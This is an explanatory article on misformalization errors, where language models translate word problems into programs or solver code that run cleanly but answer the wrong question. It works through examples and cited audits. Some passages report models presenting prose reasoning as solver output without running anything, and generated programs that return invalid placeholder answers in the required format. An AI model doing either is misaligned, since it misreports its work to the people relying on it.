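# Misformalization errors when language models translate problems into executable programs

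## How a program can run correctly and answer the wrong question

A large language model produces text in reply to text. Given a problem in words, such as a sum about loaves of bread or a puzzle about who sits where, it can reply with a prose chain, which researchers call chain of thought, working through the reasoning and arithmetic step by step in ordinary language. It can also write a program and leave the calculation to a machine. This is appealing for problems with a definite answer, because language models make mistakes in long calculations that ordinary software does not.

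It splits the work into two steps. In the translation step, the language model turns the problem's words into a program. In the execution step, a machine runs that program to get the answer. The machine may be an interpreter, which carries out code in a language such as Python, or a solver, which is software that searches for values satisfying stated constraints, or for the best such values. Either way it receives the program and never the problem. Suppose the model has made a misformalization, meaning a mistake in translation that makes the program state a different problem from the one given. The machine will then solve that different problem, and solve it correctly. The usual result is a silent failure: a wrong result with no error message. (A bug in the program's own search procedure can cause one too.)

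### PAL and Program of Thoughts

Two groups of researchers published the basic method at almost the same time. Gao, Madaan and colleagues (2022), in *PAL* (program-aided language models), start from few-shot prompting, in which the prompt gives a few solved examples and then a new question, and the model continues the pattern. To elicit reasoning in prose, each example contains a question, some reasoning and an answer. PAL's examples write the reasoning as Python statements, with any ordinary sentences as comments that the interpreter skips, and omit the final answer because the model no longer has to supply it. In one example, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3 balls each. The code sets `tennis_balls = 5` and `bought_balls = 2 * 3`, then `answer = tennis_balls + bought_balls`, without stating the total, 11. For a new question, the model writes code in the same style, a Python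 interpreter runs it once, and PAL takes the resulting value as its answer.

When Gao and colleagues had the model write Python and also work out the result itself, it solved 23.2% of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. It solved 72.0% when an interpreter ran the code.

Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, divide the work in the same way and give a simple argument for it. If a model gets each addition right 90% of the time, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A few lines of Python can express the same additions as a loop, which the interpreter will run without arithmetic errors. Their programs can also call SymPy, a Python library for algebra, so the model only has to write an equation for the library to solve.

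Chen and colleagues also tested the method without examples, giving the model only an instruction. The model then sometimes put its reasoning into comments, which the interpreter ignores, so they discouraged this by lowering the probability of the `#` character that opens a comment in Python. For some multiple-choice questions, the program supplies only an intermediate result. In one, the code finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours, but the question asks for a time of day, so the model uses the number to finish the reasoning in words. The model can also make errors in this last step, when it translates the program's output into an answer.

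All of this assumes that someone actually runs the code. *Know Your Limits* (2026), on legal reasoning with a logic solver, describes models that wrote results in the solver's style without executing anything. The paper calls this "scope laundering", and it was among the more common failures in the analysis. Such an answer is a chain of reasoning in prose, presented as solver output, and has none of the reliability that execution provides.

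When the program runs, Gao and colleagues promise an accurate answer "given the correctly predicted programmatic steps", so accuracy depends mostly on whether the model predicted those steps correctly.

### The bakery problem

Gao and colleagues introduce their method with a problem that shows why. A bakery bakes 200 loaves. It sells 93 in the morning and 39 in the afternoon, and a grocery store returns 6 unsold loaves. How many loaves does the bakery have left? The returned loaves add to the bakery's stock, so the answer is 200 − 93 − 39 + 6 = 74.

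The prose chain printed in the paper adds 93 and 39 to get 132, then computes 200 − 132 − 6 = 62. It is a curious example with which to argue for an interpreter, since every sum in it is right. The chain goes wrong by treating the returned loaves as gone. A program can make exactly the same mistake:

```python
loaves_baked = 200
sold_morning = 93
sold_afternoon = 39
loaves_returned = 6
answer = loaves_baked - sold_morning - sold_afternoon - loaves_returned
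print(answer)
```

Python runs this without complaint and prints 62. With a plus sign in place of the last minus, it prints 74.

A chain that reads the problem correctly may still make an arithmetic error, such as taking 93 + 39 to be 122 and so arriving at 84. Moving the chain into code fixes this error, because Python does the addition, but it does not fix the misreading. A variable called `loaves_returned` may suggest to a human reader that something should go up, but the interpreter treats the name as an arbitrary label, and `x4` would work as well. Python therefore subtracts 6 from 68 without raising an error, although that calculation would be right only if the grocery store had taken six more loaves away.

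A model may misread problems more or less often when it writes code than when it writes prose. Any such difference would come from the format's effect on the translation step, not from executing the program.

### The same step with solvers and proof assistants

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) uses a language model to translate logic problems for four kinds of solver. One example is a puzzle about five books on a shelf, with the clue that the blue book is to the right of the yellow one. The model gives each book a position from 1 to 5 and writes `blue_book > yellow_book`, and a constraint solver finds positions that satisfy this and the other clues. If the model had written `<` instead, the solver could still have returned an arrangement, but with the blue book to the left of the yellow one.

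Optimization solvers, which look for the cheapest or most profitable plan, add a stage to the translation. *SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the description in words, a mathematical model (the quantities to decide, the objective and the constraints) and the code that implements the model. A mistake can enter between the description and the model or between the model and the code. For instance, if the model omits a limit on working hours, the feasible set, meaning all the solutions the constraints allow, becomes too large, and the solver may well return a plan that is optimal under the model but that nobody could carry out.

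Proof assistants are programs that check mathematical proofs written in a formal language. When a model translates the statement of a theorem for Lean, a widely used proof assistant, *Beyond Compilation* (2026) separately requires that the translation compile and that it express the same claim as the original wording. *The Faithfulness Gap* (2026) uses the example "Every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum" (for sets of real numbers, compact means closed and bounded). The faithful Lean version adds the unstated condition that the set is not empty. Without that condition the statement is false, since an empty set has no point at which a function could attain a maximum. Attempts to prove the false statement will fail, so someone may notice the missing condition.

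A mistranslation is worse when the resulting statement is still provable. The theorem is that there is some point *x* in the set such that *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*) for every *y*. Swapping "there is some *x*" and "for every *y*" changes it to the statement that for every *y* there is some *x* with *f*(*y*) ≤ *f*(*x*). Lean will accept a proof that chooses *x* to be *y*, but the result has no bearing on maxima. *The Faithfulness Gap* warns that people may later cite inverted statements of this sort as deep results.

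### Four outcomes

A generated program has four possible outcomes: it fails to run, it runs but gives a wrong answer, it gives the right answer by luck, or it gives the right answer because the translation is correct.

A program fails to run properly if it crashes, exceeds its time limit or returns output in an unusable form. Zhou and colleagues also include code whose constraints the solver judges impossible to satisfy together. These failures are visible, but they are an imperfect guide to whether the problem was translated correctly. Contradictory constraints often come from misreading the problem, so a misformalization can cause a visible failure. But a program may also state its problem correctly and still run out of time. In *Formalize, Don't Optimize*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2026) gave programs 256 seconds to solve hard combinatorial problems such as scheduling and packing, and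 found that most of the missing answers were due to timeouts.

Programs that run but give the wrong answer are common. *Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (Vaccarino, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) sorts 1,495 wrong outputs from tests in logic, constraint solving and planning. In 1,230 of these cases, or 82%, the program had run. The share was 88% in logic, 39% in constraint solving and 100% in planning. However, 116 of the planning failures came from misprinted benchmark problems, where a model could translate the text accurately and still score zero. Excluding them lowers the overall share to about 81%.

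A wrong program can return the correct answer by luck. If the grocery store in the loaves problem returned none, the program with the wrong sign would print 68, which is correct. An optimization program can likewise omit a limit without changing the answer if the best plan would never have reached that limit. Luck is more likely when a question has only two or three possible answers. Vaccarino and colleagues concede that their own scores for logic and constraint solving have this weakness, since a formalization may return the correct answer while stating something unintended, which a different query would expose. Beiser and Penz (2025), in *Making LLMs Reason?*, point out that Logic-LM guesses at random when a program fails to run, so some of the answers scored as correct are lucky guesses.

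A program can print the correct answer even if it mistranslates the problem. Both bakery programs print 68 when no loaves are returned, and their answers differ only when some are. A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the translation is correct, and only a program with a correct translation can be trusted when the numbers change.

### Run rate and accuracy among programs that run

Two measurements follow from these outcomes. The run rate is the share of generated programs that execute and return an answer in the required form. Accuracy among programs that run is the share of returned answers that are correct. If a model writes programs for *N* problems, *R* of them return an answer and *C* of those answers are correct, then

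*C*/*N* = (*R*/*N*) × (*C*/*R*),

that is, overall accuracy is the run rate multiplied by accuracy among programs that run. Beiser and Penz report all three quantities, under the names execution-rate, execution-accuracy and overall-accuracy.

A high run rate can accompany poor accuracy. In one experiment, GPT-4o-mini, a small and now outdated model, translated 500 true-or-false puzzles into a logic language. The example in its prompt used bare labels such as `p1` instead of meaningful names. Of the resulting programs, 86.0% ran, but only 49.3% of those gave the right answer, about the same as random guessing.

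In a more recent comparison, Wang and colleagues had GPT-5.3-Codex write programs for 100 combinatorial problems in three forms: plain Python, in which the model designs the search itself; Python that hands the search to a solver library called OR-Tools; and MiniZinc, a language for stating constraints, with the same solver behind it. Each program had to handle many instances of its problem, 4,577 in all, so the percentages are shares of instances, not programs. A trusted program, called a reference verifier, determined correctness by checking returned solutions against the original problem's requirements.

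| Form of program | Run rate | Accuracy among programs that run | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 78.1% | 81.2% | 63.4% |
| Python with OR-Tools | 78.6% | 89.3% | 70.2% |
| MiniZinc with OR-Tools | 56.5% | 92.4% | 52.2% |

When a MiniZinc program returns an answer, it is correct 92.4% of the time, the highest rate of any form, but MiniZinc also produces the fewest correct answers overall. Which form is better depends on how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer. MiniZinc programs must pass checks on their types and structure before they can return anything, which removes some bad translations and leaves a different set of instances from the ones Python answered. The 92.4% therefore doesn't show that the model translates best into MiniZinc. Part of Python's lower figure also has nothing to do with translation, because some of the hand-written searches returned a workable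 solution that was not the best one. These programs failed silently even though they may have represented the problem correctly.

Accuracy among programs that run does not measure the share of correct translations, because it counts a wrong translation as a success if it happens to produce the right answer, and a correct translation as a failure if the search is faulty.

### Two senses of "faithful"

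Writers use "faithful" in two senses. A faithful translation is a program that states the same problem as the original words, and *Beyond Compilation* uses the word this way. A faithful record is a text or program that shows how the model produced its answer, and Beiser and Penz use this sense to define a faithful reasoning chain.

The bakery program that prints 62 mistranslates the problem, but it accurately shows how 62 was computed, because Python ran those lines to get it. The code does not show why the model wrote a minus sign. A program can also translate the problem faithfully without showing how the model got its answer, since the model might reach 74 some other way and then write a correct program to match.

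The two senses of "faithful" are easy to confuse. Pan and colleagues describe Logic-LM's reasoning as "guaranteed to be faithful as long as the problem formulation is correct". That condition is needed only if "faithful" means that the answer also fits the problem, because an answer follows from a wrong program just as strictly as from a correct one. Canoğlu and Qara (2026), in *Prove What You Can*, are more careful. Their system uses a theorem prover to check the individual steps of a model's proof, but they don't assume that the steps that pass explain the model's internal reasoning. They also don't treat a failed check as proof that a step was invalid, since the prover checks only the formal version that a model wrote of that step.

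## Recognising the errors: misread quantities, units, boundaries and wrong models

A van costs £45 a day to hire, plus 20p for each mile beyond a free allowance of 100 miles a day. The firm pools the allowance over the whole hire, so unused miles from one day count towards the others. A customer has the van from Monday to Thursday inclusive and drives 520 miles.

That makes four days, at £180, with 400 free miles. The other 120 miles cost £24, and the bill comes to £204. In Python:

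```python
days = 4
miles = 520
daily_rate = 45
rate_per_mile = 0.20
free_miles = 100 * days
extra_miles = max(0, miles - free_miles)
print(daily_rate * days + rate_per_mile * extra_miles)
```

This prints 204.0. Now suppose that the model gets one line wrong.

| Faulty line | Misreading | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| `days = 3` | Monday to Thursday is three days | £179 |
| `rate_per_mile = 20` | 20p is £20 | £2,580 |
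| `free_miles = 100` | The allowance is 100 miles in all | £264 |

Each of these programs runs without an error message. Anyone who has hired a van would question a bill of £2,580, but £179 and £264 both look reasonable. The size of the error in the bill doesn't reliably show how serious the misreading was. Leaving out a whole day takes £45 off the hire charge but also removes 100 free miles, which adds back £20, so the bill falls by only £25.

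Leaving out `max(0, ...)` is another one-line fault, but the program still prints 204.0 because the customer drove further than the allowance. If the customer had driven only 300 miles, the program would count -100 extra miles and take £20 off the hire charge. The problem doesn't mention a refund for unused miles, and a human reader would not expect one.

### Wrong values and wrong formulas

Chen and colleagues sort mistakes like these into two kinds. In a value-grounding error, such as `days = 3` or `rate_per_mile = 20`, a variable gets the wrong number from the problem. In a logic error, the variables hold the right numbers but the program combines them wrongly.

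The misread allowance could count as either kind of error. In the faulty line above, `free_miles` holds the wrong number. But the model might instead have written `free_miles_per_day = 100`, which is right, and then subtracted that from 520 without multiplying by the number of days. The misreading and the £264 bill would be the same, but the mistake would count as a logic error. The label depends partly on how the program divides the calculation into variables.

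Chen and colleagues counted both kinds by hand in TAT-QA, a set of questions about the tables and text of financial reports. They checked 198 numerical questions on which OpenAI's Codex had been marked wrong, and found only value-grounding errors in 47%, only logic errors in 33% and both in 15%. They believed that Codex's answer was correct in the remaining 5%. Misread values therefore contributed to 62% of the cases and faulty formulas to 48%.

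This is an early split, from a model that OpenAI has long since replaced, and the source material probably explains much of it. The van problem contains four numbers and two weekdays, all of which the program needs. A financial report, however, may show the same item for several years, next to other items with similar names. The prompt also flattened each table into lines of text with a vertical bar between columns. A model that must pick two figures from such a table has many chances to pick a wrong one.

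### Units and boundaries

Python stores 20 and 0.20 as numbers without units, so it will multiply miles by pence and add the result to pounds without raising an error. *OptArgus* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) catalogues the mistakes that language models make in optimization programs and includes a subtler case, in which the task is to minimise a data centre's electricity bill. The price is in yuan per kilowatt-hour and the servers' power is in kilowatts, so the cost of each period is the price times the power times the length of the period in hours. A program that leaves out the length adds up yuan per hour instead of yuan.

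Nobody would notice the error with one-hour periods, because the missing factor is 1. With half-hour periods, the program reports twice the true bill. If electricity is the only cost, the program still picks the right plan, because doubling every plan's cost doesn't change which is cheapest. But if the objective also includes a cost stated directly in yuan, such as a charge for switching a server on, the program gives electricity too much weight and may choose the wrong plan.

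Models used to get many of the conversions themselves wrong. *NUMCoT* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2024) tested chat models of the time on conversions such as 856 grams into milligrams, without code. ChatGPT got 48.0% right in English when it answered directly and 77.3% when prompted to think step by step. Some of the failures may have been arithmetic errors, which an interpreter would have prevented, but a model writing code must still supply the conversion factor, here `1000`.

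Boundary errors are mistakes about where a range starts or stops. One example is `days = 3`. A model may produce it by misreading "inclusive", or by reading the word correctly and then counting the days with a loop over `range(1, 4)`, which in Python gives 1, 2 and 3. Both mistakes result in a bill of £179.

Li and colleagues give several examples from planning problems. A model may apply the opening stock to the end of the first period instead of its start, which shifts the whole plan by one period. It may reverse an inequality, so that a production line's maximum output becomes its minimum. Misreading a small word can do as much damage. If every flight needs exactly one captain but the program requires at least one, the solver can assign two captains to the same flight.

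Some evidence suggests that boundary errors become more prominent as models improve. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Error Classification of Large Language Models on Math Word Problems*, collected 304,865 wrong solutions from 15 models, had GPT-4o describe the errors, and grouped the descriptions into 39 kinds. Misunderstood requirements made up 11.93% of the errors of GPT-3.5-turbo and 4.83% of those of the later o1-mini. Failure to consider boundary conditions was absent from GPT-3.5-turbo's errors but made up 2.33% of GPT-4o's. The study covered solutions to word problems in general, not specifically programs, and GPT-4o diagnosed its own mistakes as well as other models'. GPT-3.5-turbo's solutions may also have gone wrong before boundary conditions mattered, so GPT-4o is not necessarily worse at handling them.

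### Feasible sets that are too large or too small

Unlike the van problem, which has one bill to calculate, many of the problems that people give to solvers require a choice, and misreading them changes which choices the program allows.

Suppose a firm has to move 10 pallets in one trip. It owns six vans, which carry 3 pallets each and cost £45 to run, and two lorries, which carry 5 each and cost £70. Only one employee has a licence to drive a lorry. In the constraint language MiniZinc, a program for finding the cheapest fleet looks like this:

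```
var 0..6: vans;
var 0..2: lorries;
constraint 3*vans + 5*lorries >= 10;
constraint lorries <= 1;
solve minimize 45*vans + 70*lorries;
```

The feasible set contains every combination that satisfies both constraints, such as four vans for £180. The cheapest is two vans and a lorry, for £160.

If the model omits the licence rule, `constraint lorries <= 1`, the program is under-constrained because its feasible set includes combinations that the original problem forbids. The solver returns two lorries, for £140, as the optimal solution. If the model instead treats the licence rule as a ban on lorries and writes `lorries = 0`, the program is over-constrained because its feasible set excludes combinations that the problem allows. The solver then returns four vans. The firm could carry out that plan, but it would pay £20 more than necessary.

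Over-constraint can also rule out every solution. A model might translate "move 10 pallets" into a requirement that the fleet have exactly 10 spaces, writing `=` instead of `>=`. No combination of vans with at most one lorry has exactly 10 spaces, so the solver reports that there is no solution, which at least makes the failure visible.

Wang and colleagues define these faults by comparing the original problem's feasible set, *F*, with the program's, *G*. The program is over-constrained if *G* is a proper subset of *F* (*G* ⊊ *F*). It is under-constrained, or wrong in some related way, if *G* contains anything outside *F* (*G* ⊄ *F*). A program can have both faults at once, excluding some valid solutions and admitting some invalid ones.

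Over-constraint alone never produces a solution that breaks the problem's rules. If the problem asks only for a valid arrangement, with nothing to optimise, every solution an over-constrained program finds is correct. An under-constrained program may return a solution that breaks the rules, though the solver may happen to pick a valid one. Anyone who studies only wrong answers will therefore see under-constraint more often than over-constraint, which often leads to a correct answer or no answer.

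A model may under-constrain a program by omitting a rule, or by replacing a requirement on each item with a requirement on the total. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, every customer must receive what they ordered, but the program requires only that total deliveries equal total orders. Some customers can then receive too much and others nothing. In another, a delivery route must visit every customer, and the program requires one arrival and one departure at each. Several separate loops would satisfy that requirement, but a van cannot drive a route made of disconnected loops.

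Over-constraint sometimes begins as a guess that the model writes down as a fact. One of Wang and colleagues' problems is to cover a bus timetable with as few driver shifts as possible. The data include a lower bound on the number of shifts, `min_num_shifts`. When the prompt asked only for a correct program, GPT-5.3-Codex left the solver to minimise the total. When the prompt also asked for efficiency, the final program contained this line:

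```
var min_num_shifts..min_num_shifts: total_shifts;
```

Both ends of the range are set to the lower bound, so the total must equal it. A comment in the code described the bound as the "known optimal cardinality", meaning the smallest possible number of shifts, but nobody had shown that it was. Whenever the true minimum is higher, the program has no solution. The share of instances it solved correctly fell from 75% to 8.3%.

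### How Wang and colleagues audited the failures

In 58 of the benchmark's 100 problems, any arrangement that satisfies the constraints is correct, and the other 42 require the best one. The model receives a description in words, the input data types and the required output format, but not the data for any instance. Besides GPT-5.3-Codex, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2.

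Each program first ran on a small instance, to check that its output had the right form, and then on a harder one with a 30-second limit. Neither check tested whether the answer was correct. If a program failed either check, the model could revise it up to four times.

Wang and colleagues excluded instances that their reference solver could not settle within 256 seconds. Their published comparisons, including the run rates and accuracies given earlier for GPT-5.3-Codex, therefore use 2,565 of the 4,577 instances.

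The audit covers Python programs that use the OR-Tools solver, written in response to the prompt that asked only for correctness. Together, the three models' programs returned 939 wrong answers. Of these, 837 broke the original problem's constraints, and most of the rest were valid but not optimal. Wang and colleagues examined the twelve problems with the most constraint-breaking answers, which account for 750 of the 837, and concluded that every one was a mistranslation.

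| Cause | Failures | Share of 750 |
|---|---|---|
| A remembered template replaces the problem | 120 | 16% |
| The program omits a constraint | 282 | 38% |
| The model guesses an output convention wrongly | 270 | 36% |
| The model misreads a special input value | 78 | 10% |

These shares are less precise than they look, so the audit is better evidence of which errors occur than of how often they occur. The auditors assigned each problem's failures to a single main cause, except for one problem whose failures they split evenly between two causes, so problems with more instances count for more. The 10% for special input values comes from two problems. The counts printed for the individual problems also add up to 736, not 750.

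**A remembered template.** In the travelling purchaser problem, a buyer has a shopping list and must choose which cities to visit, and what to buy in each, at the lowest total cost. It resembles the better-known travelling salesman problem, in which the route has to pass through every city. GPT-5.3-Codex and DeepSeek-V3.2 both imposed the salesman's route. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote:

```python
arcs = [(i, j, x[(i, j)]) for (i, j) in x]
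model.AddCircuit(arcs)
```

Here `x` records which journeys the buyer makes, and `AddCircuit` requires those journeys to form a single loop through every city. But the description allows the buyer to skip cities where there is nothing to buy.

Wang and colleagues say that the model "names the problem before it reads it". The code is consistent with that, but it shows only a constraint that belongs to a different problem. The classification is also a little odd, because forcing the buyer through every city is over-constraint, which would make the routes needlessly long but still valid. By the paper's own definitions, they should count as suboptimal, not as breaking the constraints. These programs must have had another fault, and the auditors also report a missing link between purchases and the route. The auditors split this problem's failures in half, so the template's real share may be below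 16%.

**A program may omit a constraint** that the problem description states. The descriptions list four to ten constraints, some in running prose and others in the notes on input and output. If a program includes only seven out of nine, the solver still receives a consistent problem, solves it and reports success. The auditors couldn't show a faulty line for this type of error because the constraint is missing from the program. The problems affected include nonograms, picture puzzles with number clues for each row and column, and a routing problem with a time window for each visit. On Coin Grid, a puzzle about placing coins on a board, all three models' programs broke the constraints in exactly 25 instances.

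**A wrong output convention.** In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors among themselves. The program must return a list, `successors`, that gives the next patient–donor pair in each cycle of swaps. Pairs that take part in no swap also need an entry. All three models gave such a pair its own number, `successors[v] = v`. The reference verifier does not accept this as "no exchange", and it rejected 35 to 37 answers from each model. It can be similarly unclear whether a tour should list its starting point once or twice, or how to mark an unused rack in a storage problem.

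**A misread input value.** Data files often use a special number to mean "no connection" or "not allowed". In one problem, a character has to find a route without running out of fuel, and `fuels[i][j]` is the fuel needed to go from *i* to *j*. GPT-5.3-Codex's program treated a value of 0 as a missing road, but 0 means that the road exists and takes no fuel. A condition such as `if fuels[i][j] > 0` has this effect and excludes every such road. This too is over-constraint, so it doesn't by itself explain why the verifier found the returned routes invalid.

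### Conventions that the description never stated

It seems unlikely that the kidney exchange failures were all mistranslations. The programs may have stated the right problem and found the best set of swaps, then reported it in a notation that the verifier did not recognise. The benchmark's descriptions rarely specify such notation, so the models had to guess, and three models from three companies made the same guess, which a human programmer might well have made too.

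Wang and colleagues come close to saying this. They point out that all three models tend to fail on the same problems, and take this as strong evidence that the problem statements are at fault. Their counts only partly support the argument. Of the twelve audited problems, five produced constraint-breaking answers from every model, and these account for about 61% of the failures. Another five did so for only one model. The wording is less likely to be at fault in those five, although other models may also have failed on them, since the count leaves out programs that returned nothing.

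It seems fairer to blame the task than the model for a wrong guess about an unstated output convention. These models had nobody to ask, and the checks on their programs tested only the form of the output, which was fine. There is still a case for blaming the model. A program that solves the right problem is of little use to the user if the next piece of software can't read its output, and a careful programmer would ask about an ambiguous format, or at least write the assumption in a comment.

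Misreading a special input value, by contrast, is a misformalization. A program that bans free journeys states a different problem, so its answer would be wrong in any notation. This is true even though the model may be just as blameless, since the descriptions rarely explain these values either.

Excluding the 270 failures over output conventions leaves 480, of which omitted constraints make up 59%, templates 25% and misread special input values 16%. Output conventions and special input values together account for 46% of all audited failures, so nearly half may have depended on something the description did not state.

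Other researchers have met the same difficulty. In Chen and colleagues' study, 5% of the "failures" looked correct, and the planning benchmark discussed earlier contained misprinted problems. Sun and colleagues found that GPT-4o's errors on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems, often came from ambiguous wording rather than a weakness in the model. The van problem would also be ambiguous if it didn't say that the firm pools the allowance. A program that gave each day its own 100 miles would then be a fair reading, though it couldn't run without the customer's mileage for each day.

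### Faults in a hand-written search

Wang and colleagues found the same mistranslations in the plain Python programs, which had no solver to call, and also found faults in the search itself. Some programs had off-by-one base cases, where a repeated calculation starts or stops one step too early or too late. Others discarded valid solutions to save time, or stopped before finding the best one. These search bugs are not misformalizations, but they also cause silent failures.

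The strangest cases are programs that give up and return something anyway. In one problem the task is to pack smaller squares into a large one. GPT-5.3-Codex's program contains these lines:

```python
if n > 34 or size > 90:
    return {"placements": [[0, 0] for _ in range(n)]}
```

If an instance is too big, the program puts every square in the same corner. The output has the required form, so it counts as an answer. DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote a similar program for a puzzle that requires a circuit of knight's moves on a chessboard. The program tries 20 random starts. If they all fail, a fallback with the comment "Create a simple path and hope for the best" lists the squares row by row, which is not a path a knight can follow.

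Wang and colleagues estimated how many of the wrong answers in plain Python came from the search by comparing them with the same model's results with OR-Tools. They blamed the translation if a model failed on a problem both ways, and the search if it failed only in plain Python. On this basis, search faults caused about 63% of GPT-5.3-Codex's 377 wrong answers, 51% of DeepSeek-V3.2's 739 and 29% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 262. The method is rough, since a model can misread a problem on one attempt and not on the next. Gemini's share is lower partly because its programs tended to return nothing rather than a made-up answer.

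### Reversed objectives and fractional vans

A program can have the wrong objective even when its feasible set is exactly right. If the model writes `maximize` instead of `minimize` in the pallet problem, the solver returns six vans and a lorry, at a cost of £340. The firm could carry out this plan, and it is optimal for the program as written, but it is the most expensive plan available.

Li and colleagues separate two versions of this error. The model may reverse the objective in the mathematical formulation, or it may write the formulation correctly and then tell the solver to maximise when it should minimise. A reversed sign on a single term is harder to spot than either. In one of their examples, a warehouse's costs include a penalty for running out of stock. If that term has a minus sign, the program still minimises cost, but each shortage now lowers the total.

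The model may also choose a wrong objective that sounds like the right one. A company that delivers chilled food might want to keep its longest route as short as possible, so that no food spends too long in a van. A program that instead minimises the total distance of all routes could send one van on a very long trip and the rest on short ones, and the food on the long trip might spoil.

Mistakes in the objective appear to be fairly rare. Li and colleagues list 83 types of error in four families: the objective, the variables, the constraints, and code that departs from a correct formulation. Specialists checked 6,292 formulations from 13 models, along with the code for each, and marked which families of error each output contained. They found mistakes in the objective in 92 outputs, in the constraints in 571 and in the variables in 1,126. The code didn't match the formulation in 675 outputs,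 but 397 of those came from one small model, Qwen3-4b.

These counts leave out the strongest commercial models of the time, which made too few mistakes on such problems to be worth labelling. They also don't show which variable errors were most common, because the labels give only the family of each error. Some errors in the variables family, such as redundant variables, mainly slow the solver down and don't change the problem.

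Treating a whole number as continuous is a variable error that does change the problem. If the pallet program declares `var 0.0..6.0: vans`, the solver returns one lorry and one and two-thirds vans, for £145. Rounding up to two vans happens to give the right plan, but the solver's cost is £15 too low. In other problems, the rounded plan may break a constraint or cost more than necessary. Rounding makes even less sense for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to open a warehouse, where the program may return 0.4.

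The opposite mistake is to restrict a continuous quantity to whole numbers. If a recipe needs 2.4 kg of an ingredient, the program can then use only 2 or 3 kg, and it may find no valid mixture even though one exists.

Declaring the number of vans as a continuous variable can also produce an error that doesn't show in the output. If the firm has 11 pallets to move instead of 10, the cheapest plan is one lorry and exactly two vans, even when fractions are allowed. The solver returns this plan and the correct cost of £160, although the program would still allow two-thirds of a van.

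## Reading a program against its problem to find the mistake

None of these errors produces a message, so someone has to find them by comparing the program with the problem. Here is another attempt at the van-hire bill, with three mistakes in it:

```python
def hire_cost():
    daily_rate = 45
    rate_per_mile = 0.20
    free_miles_per_day = 100
    days = 4
    miles = 520
    vat_rate = 0.20

    hire_charge = daily_rate * days
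    extra_miles = miles - free_miles_per_day
    mileage_charge = extra_miles * rate_per_mile

    return (hire_charge + mileage_charge) * (1 + vat_rate)
```

The program returns 316.8, but the customer owes £204. A reader who doesn't know the right bill can still find all three mistakes by working through the program in a fixed order.

### Dividing up the program

*Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (Al-Khalili, Howell and Klakow, 2025) divides a program into transcription, which copies information from the problem into variables; processing, which calculates with those variables; and results collection, which returns the answer. In `hire_cost`, the first six lines are transcription, the next three are processing, and the last returns the result. One line can do more than one of these jobs. The `return` line also adds up the charges and applies a tax, so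 a reader who assumes it only returns the result will miss a calculation.

Transcription is the quickest part to check, because each number should match something in the wording. Checking the processing takes more thought, because it has to match the relationships between the numbers. Al-Khalili and colleagues read 20 programs to find out why two weaker models did badly with library functions, and found that 18 used the wrong mathematical concept and 2 copied the facts wrongly. Chen and colleagues found that misread values were far more common, but their problems came with long financial tables. A short word problem gives the model less to miscopy, so the reader should spend most of their time on the processing.

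### From the problem to the code, and back

The next step is to go through the problem phrase by phrase and find the code that deals with each one.

| In the problem | In the program | Result |
|---|---|---|
| £45 a day | `daily_rate * days` | Correct |
| 20p for each extra mile | `extra_miles * rate_per_mile` | Correct, in pounds |
| Only miles beyond the allowance cost money | `miles - free_miles_per_day` | Nothing stops this going below zero |
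| 100 free miles a day, pooled over the hire | No line multiplies 100 by `days` | Missing |
| Monday to Thursday inclusive | `days = 4` | Correct |
| 520 miles | `miles = 520` | Correct |

Reading in this direction finds omissions. Someone who reads only the code is unlikely to notice a missing rule, because no line looks suspicious. Omitted constraints were the largest group in Wang and colleagues' audit of solver programs. Listing the phrases before looking at the code is probably best, since a plausible line of code can suggest a reading of the problem that the reader would not otherwise have chosen.

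Reading from the code back to the problem finds details the model invented. Every line must be justified by the problem's wording or by general knowledge. Nothing in the problem justifies `vat_rate = 0.20`, and general knowledge doesn't either, since prices for private customers in Britain normally include VAT. This check would also have caught the error in the bus-timetable program, which fixed the number of shifts at its lower bound.

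### Constants, unused quantities, boundaries and the returned value

Some mistakes get through both passes because the reader matches words or digits too loosely. The number 0.20 appears twice in `hire_cost`, once for 20p a mile and once for VAT. A reader who only checks that each number occurs somewhere in the problem will find "20p" and accept both. The check has to cover what each number stands for, including its unit.

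Unused quantities are easy to find, and many code editors highlight them. They may be harmless, since word problems sometimes include irrelevant numbers, but each one needs an explanation. `hire_cost` uses all its variables, but it uses `days` in only one calculation, when the number of days should affect both the hire charge and the free allowance. It therefore helps to check how many calculations each fact should affect, as well as whether the program uses it at all.

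To check boundaries, the reader can count the days one by one and then consider a customer on either side of the allowance. Someone who drove only 50 miles would get money back, which exposes the missing `max(0, ...)`. The returned value also needs checking. The required answer is the whole bill in pounds, so a function that returned `mileage_charge`, or the bill in pence, would be wrong even if every earlier line were right.

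Printing intermediate values can help too. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people checking generated analyses often switched between an intermediate value and the code that produced it. In the mileage example, `extra_miles` is 420, which cannot be right for someone who drove 520 miles with 400 free.

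A program can pass all these checks and still be wrong. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which Martin will lose 1.25 pounds a week if he eats Cheerios for breakfast and gain 1.75 pounds a week if he eats donuts. The question is how much his weight will differ between the two diets after five weeks. The program has all the right constants and uses every one, but it subtracts the five-week loss from the five-week gain and gets 2.5 pounds. The two diets move his weight in opposite directions, so the answer is 8.75 + 6.25 = 15 pounds. To find the mistake, the reader has to put the subtraction into words and ask whether it makes sense to subtract a loss from a gain here.

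### The same mistakes in a prose chain

A prose chain with the same misreadings might run as follows:

> The customer has the van for four days, which costs 4 × £45 = £180. The first 100 miles are free, so they pay for 520 − 100 = 420 miles. At 20p a mile that comes to £84, making £264. With VAT at 20%, the bill is £316.80.

In the prose chain, "The first 100 miles are free" omits "a day" from the problem's "100 miles a day". A reader with no programming experience could spot the difference, because both are in ordinary English. The program gives a different clue, since it keeps "per day" in the name `free_miles_per_day` but subtracts this daily figure from the mileage for the whole trip.

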